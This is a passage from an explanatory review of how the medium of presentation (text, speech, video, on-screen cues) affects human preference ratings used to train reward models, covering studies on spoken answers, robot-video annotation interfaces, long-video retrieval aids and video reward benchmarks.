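The smaller rating gaps in speech matter to developers who convert ratings into choices. A developer who treated any gap below 20 points as a tie would discard about half of the listeners' preferences, because their median gap when they picked a winner was 20 points. The developer would discard fewer of the readers' preferences, because their median gap was 34 points.

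Listeners also gave higher ratings than readers on average. PRISM includes ratings from the people who originally talked to the chatbots. The new readers' average was within half a point of theirs, but the listeners' was about seven points higher. A reward model trained on a mixture of read and heard ratings would need a correction for this difference, but choices between two answers in the same medium would not, because the shift cancels out.

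Longer answers got higher ratings in both media, but the same increase in length raised readers' ratings about 40% more than listeners'. This difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Listeners cannot see how long an answer is, and a long answer takes longer to hear than to skim. Broukhim and colleagues cite earlier work by Cho and colleagues in which people penalised wordiness more heavily in speech than in text, though the best speech-adapted model in that work gave longer answers than the model it started from.

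People also rated the second answer about 2.6 points higher than the first, whether they were reading or listening. Text interfaces can reduce this effect by showing both answers side by side, but recordings have to play one after the other. In 23% of comparisons, listeners went back to the first recording after hearing the second.

Randomising the order stops this effect from favouring any particular kind of answer, though it still adds noise. The researchers recommend collecting ratings because developers can adjust them for order afterwards. Developers who collect only choices can make a similar correction by adding a constant c to the Bradley-Terry model:

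log-odds of choosing the second answer = r(second) − r(first) + c.

Training then estimates c along with the scores. This requires a record of which answer came first.

### How the voice changes the result

All the recordings in the main study used one neutral female voice. In two smaller tests with new participants, Broukhim and colleagues varied first the voice and then how participants received the earlier conversation. Each test used 30 of the original prompts, so differences are comparable only within a test.

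| Test | Presentation | Average rating gap when someone picked a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Text | 41.4 |
| Voice | Original voice | 29.3 |
| Voice | Male voice from the same software | 28.1 |
| Voice | Higher-pitched female voice from other software | 26.1 |
| Voice | More expressive voice from other software | 36.7 |
| Conversation | Text conversation, text answers | 31.9 |
| Conversation | Text conversation, spoken answers | 19.0 |
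| Conversation | Everything spoken in one voice | 16.5 |
| Conversation | User and chatbot spoken in different voices | 29.1 |

The expressive voice reduced the difference between speech and text by about 60%, and using two voices removed most of it. A flat, uniform voice may therefore make answers sound more alike than they are. The evidence is weak, because neither condition differed significantly from the original recordings after correction for multiple comparisons. The expressive voice was also faster and belonged to a different speaker, so expressiveness may not be the cause. In the one-voice condition, nearly half the participants gave almost every answer a similar rating, perhaps because they had lost interest.

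The expressive voice also led people to favour long answers slightly more than they did in text. The weaker length bias in the main study may therefore come from the voice used there rather than from speech in general.

Sound quality affected judgements of content too. When a participant's rating of the sound was one standard deviation higher, their rating of the answer was about eight points higher. A reward model that receives only a transcript has no information about the sound, so it may learn to score the wording low when a poor recording caused the low rating. All of these answers were written to be read, and the results may not apply to answers written for speech or to recordings of real people.

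### Using AI ratings to assign raters

Broukhim and colleagues also tested whether AI ratings could show which comparisons need more human raters. When OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the two answers very different ratings, people tended to agree with each other more, in both text and speech. Models from two other companies gave similar results.

The researchers divided the prompts into fifths by the size of the gap between GPT-4o's ratings. In the fifth with the widest gaps, one person's ratings gave the same winner as the whole panel's 78% of the time for text and 76% for speech. In the fifth with the narrowest gaps, the figures were 49% and 52%, no better than guessing.

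They suggest using two raters instead of three when the AI gap is above 23 points for text or 9 for speech. This cuts the cost of those prompts by a third, but only about a fifth of prompts qualify, so 100 prompts would need 280 ratings instead of 300, a saving of about 7%. The method also assumes that the AI model and the annotators do not share a bias. If both rate confident but wrong answers highly, the AI gap could be wide on pairs that need more checking, and the developer would assign them fewer raters.

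### What a video shows and what people miss

A written report of a robot's run contains only what its author chose to include. The author might write that an arm moved a can into a bin in seven seconds but leave out that the arm brushed against another can on the way. A video would show the contact, but viewers would have to watch the whole clip to have a fair chance of noticing it, and they might still miss it.

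The clip's length affects how long a vote takes and how much a reward model can learn from it. Christiano and colleagues tested this on their simulated robot tasks by replacing clips with single frames. With 700 simulated labels, the results differed greatly, and they concluded that single frames would need significantly more comparisons to match clips. The disadvantage of single frames is probably greater with human voters, because the program that made the labels could read a robot's speed from its recorded state, but a person cannot see speed in a still image.

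They also found that the reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips but less per frame, since each comparison yields only one answer however long the clips are. Making clips shorter than one or two seconds hardly reduced the time people took to answer, because they spend much of that time deciding rather than watching. If a decision takes three seconds on top of the viewing time, comparing a pair of two-second clips side by side takes five seconds and comparing a pair of 30-second clips takes 33, so one long comparison takes as long as six or seven short ones.

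Short clips are a poor choice when the outcome appears only later. A two-second clip may show a robot reaching towards a cup but end before the robot knocks it over. In the Atari games, annotators also found longer clips easier to judge because they gave more context.

### Pointing out details in robot videos

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) tried to help people notice more in each video. They began by interviewing 12 people who had compared clips of a robot arm moving cans. One participant had missed a minor collision. Another first treated knocking a can over as a serious failure, then changed his mind when he saw that the robot could still pick it up. When annotators change their standards partway through like this, their early and late votes reflect different criteria.

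The researchers then built an interface with four additions to the usual pair of videos:

- Buttons replay key moments, such as collisions or the point where the arm picks up the can.
- Charts show a measurement on which each clip is unusual, such as its path length or contact force.
- The first comparisons cover a wide range of behaviour, so that people can settle on their standards early.
- Messages encourage people who answer repeated comparisons consistently and suggest a break to those who do not.

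Forty-two people used either this interface or a plain one, assigned at random. Each person compared 105 pairs and then repeated 10 of them in the same session.

| | Plain video | Video with cues |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated comparison | 79% | 89% |
| Average labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Mental effort (out of 7) | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Confidence in own answers (out of 7) | 4.8 | 5.3 |

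The differences in consistency and time were statistically significant, but those in effort and confidence were not. People who watched plain videos gave less consistent answers but were about as confident in them.

If we treat inconsistency as random error, the consistency figures imply that 88% of votes were correct with plain videos and 94% with cues. Each vote with cues carried about 34% more signal, measured by (2p − 1)², where p is the share of correct votes. But each vote also took 39% longer, so the two interfaces were about equally informative per hour.

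This calculation leaves out errors that people repeat consistently, which may be where cues help most. After the session, the researchers asked the 21 people who had used plain videos which features they had failed to notice:

| Feature | People who missed it (out of 21) |
|---|---|
| Power use | 18 |
| Contact force | 14 |
| Angle between the gripper and the can | 8 |
| Speed | 7 |
| Path length | 6 |
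| Distance from the table's surface and edges | 2 |
| Collisions | 0 |

A camera cannot record power use or contact force directly, so watching more carefully would not have revealed them. If raters could not tell that a robot was pressing too hard, more votes on plain video would not teach a reward model that people dislike it.

Cues may also change what people care about. The charts show whichever measurement is most unusual, which may not be the most important one. Someone who had never thought about power use might start to penalise it because a chart highlighted it. Lyu and colleagues tested all four additions together, so we cannot tell which of them improved consistency. They had too few labels to train a reward model.

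### Displaying the score above the clip

An interface can also show the true reward of each clip. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) did this in a small test of a method that starts with a rough, hand-written reward and learns a correction from comparisons. Five volunteers answered 400 comparisons about a simulated robot arm opening a window. They saw two animations side by side, each with its total reward above it, and the researchers asked them to avoid ties.

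In the kind of comparison that Cao and colleagues illustrate, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower reward, because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. The researchers do not report how often this happened overall. They showed the reward only as a guide for close cases, and the volunteers seem to have used it that way at least some of the time.

By contrast, displaying a number in the delivery-vehicle experiment of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues moved people's choices towards it. Those participants had learned explicit scoring rules, so they had a reason to treat the number as the goal. The window task had no fixed rules about elegance, and people could judge the video as well as the numbers. Both explanations are uncertain because Cao and colleagues had no group that voted without seeing the numbers.

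With these 400 comparisons, their method learned to open the window faster and more reliably than PEBBLE did. The starting reward encouraged the arm to approach the window from the beginning, and the researchers suggest that such guidance also makes clips easier to judge. We can learn little from this result about how many comparisons people would need with video alone.

### Finding the right moment in a long video

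Comparing clips side by side becomes impractical when the evidence lasts for hours. In *PLAYLISTEVAL*, Islam and Song (2026) studied a related task in which people choose between two written answers to a question about videos. Each question draws on two segments of up to 30 minutes each. An AI model wrote a correct answer and several versions with visual errors, such as the wrong colour or gesture, that a reader could not detect from the transcript.

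Watching both segments in full could take an hour per vote, so the researchers had an AI model find the moments relevant to each part of the question and each sentence of the answers. The interface also highlighted the differences between the two answers. With these aids, annotators' median times per comparison ranged from 7 to 11 minutes.

Three people voted on each of 152 pairs. Their agreement was 0.78 on a measure similar to kappa, and 93% of votes went to the answer with the less serious errors. Both figures are much higher than is usual for preferences between chatbot answers. One reason is that these questions have right answers, so people did not have to rely on taste. The three votes on each pair cost about $4.70, even though pay averaged $8.23 an hour.

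The AI model's retrieval can also miss the decisive moment, in which case all three annotators may agree on the wrong answer. Islam and Song had earlier used the same model to check that the errors were visible in the videos, so pairs with errors it could not detect were less likely to reach the annotators. Its retrieval may therefore be less reliable on ordinary videos than it appears here.

Their tests of AI judges show how often retrieval can fail on a harder search. The judges worked from frames selected from about 100 hours of video, and the best one chose the intended answer 75% of the time. The researchers inspected 100 pairs that the strongest judges got wrong. In about 61%, the software never retrieved the decisive evidence, and in another 15% it found the right half-minute but gave the judges the wrong frames. The annotators had an easier search, because the two relevant segments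 had already been identified for the software. Islam and Song did not test people without retrieval, so the study does not measure how much retrieval reduced the annotators' accuracy.

### When the reward model sees less than the annotator

A reward model may not receive the same information as the people who voted. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI-generated videos by changing one property of a video, for example by cutting it into six parts and shuffling them, or by holding frames to make the motion stutter. The original should win each comparison, so labelling the pairs did not require human votes.

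Human raters checked whether the changes were visible. They agreed with the intended label on 347 of 360 pairs (96%) and correctly called a tie on all 64 pairs that showed the same video twice. Agreement was 100% for shuffled videos but 84% for videos made with fewer processing steps, where the loss of quality was subtler.

The 96% figure comes from pairs in which one video had a known defect, and for most pairs the researchers counted only the judgement of the quality they had changed. It therefore doesn't show how often people agree about AI-generated videos in general. In an ordinary comparison, one video may have smoother motion while the other follows the prompt more closely, and people can disagree about which matters more.

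Reward models were much worse than people at judging the order of events. On shuffled videos, the best of nine models was right 61% of the time, and six scored no better than chance. The small number of frames some models receive does not fully explain these results. When Li and colleagues increased the number of frames from four to the most each model could accept, accuracy on shuffled videos rose by an average of only 1.5 percentage points.

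If an annotator rejects a video because its events happen in the wrong order, a reward model that cannot recognise order will treat the vote as noise or attribute it to another difference between the videos. More votes of the same kind would not help until the model can represent what the annotator saw. With robots, the reward model can have information that annotators lack, because it often receives exact joint positions and speeds while they watch a video. Such a model could learn to penalise excessive force, but only if the annotators know when the force is excessive.

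Constructed pairs can sometimes replace human votes. Li and colleagues trained a reward model on 160,000 of them, and it scored 3.8 points higher on a public test of video quality than an earlier model trained from the same starting point on a larger set of human choices. When they used each reward model to train a video generator, human raters preferred the videos from the generator trained with the new model. The method needs only a few dozen human judgements per type of change, to confirm that people notice it. But the reward model can learn only the defects its designers think of, and it cannot learn from these pairs how people weigh one defect against another.

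### Text or video for the same behaviour

No published study seems to have presented the same behaviour as text to one group and as video to another, then trained a reward model on each group's votes. Any conclusion about which medium needs fewer comparisons is therefore an inference from studies of other questions.

Written reports plausibly make the learning problem smaller. If every report lists a robot's travel time, collisions and contact force, the votes mainly have to determine the weights on those three features. *CRED* needed only six comparisons for a problem of about that size. But the reward model cannot learn from these votes to penalise jerky movement if no report mentions it. People can notice more in a video, so the reward model has more to learn and probably needs more comparisons.

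Text could also produce more votes per hour. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, people using the plain interface took about 12 seconds per pair. If a pair of short reports took six seconds, annotators could cast twice as many votes. Text would then provide as much signal per hour by the (2p − 1)² measure, even if the share of correct votes fell from 88% to 77%. This would not hold if most of the extra errors had a common cause, such as reports that omit collisions.

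To compare the formats directly, researchers could randomly assign annotators to read reports, watch videos or do both, with the same pairs of robot runs and the same number of paid hours in each group. The reward models would need identical inputs, so that only the votes differed. Researchers could then test each model against a known true reward, or against careful votes by people who had both the full recordings and the measurements. Collecting the same number of votes from each group, rather than giving each the same hours, would hide the main advantage of text, which is speed.
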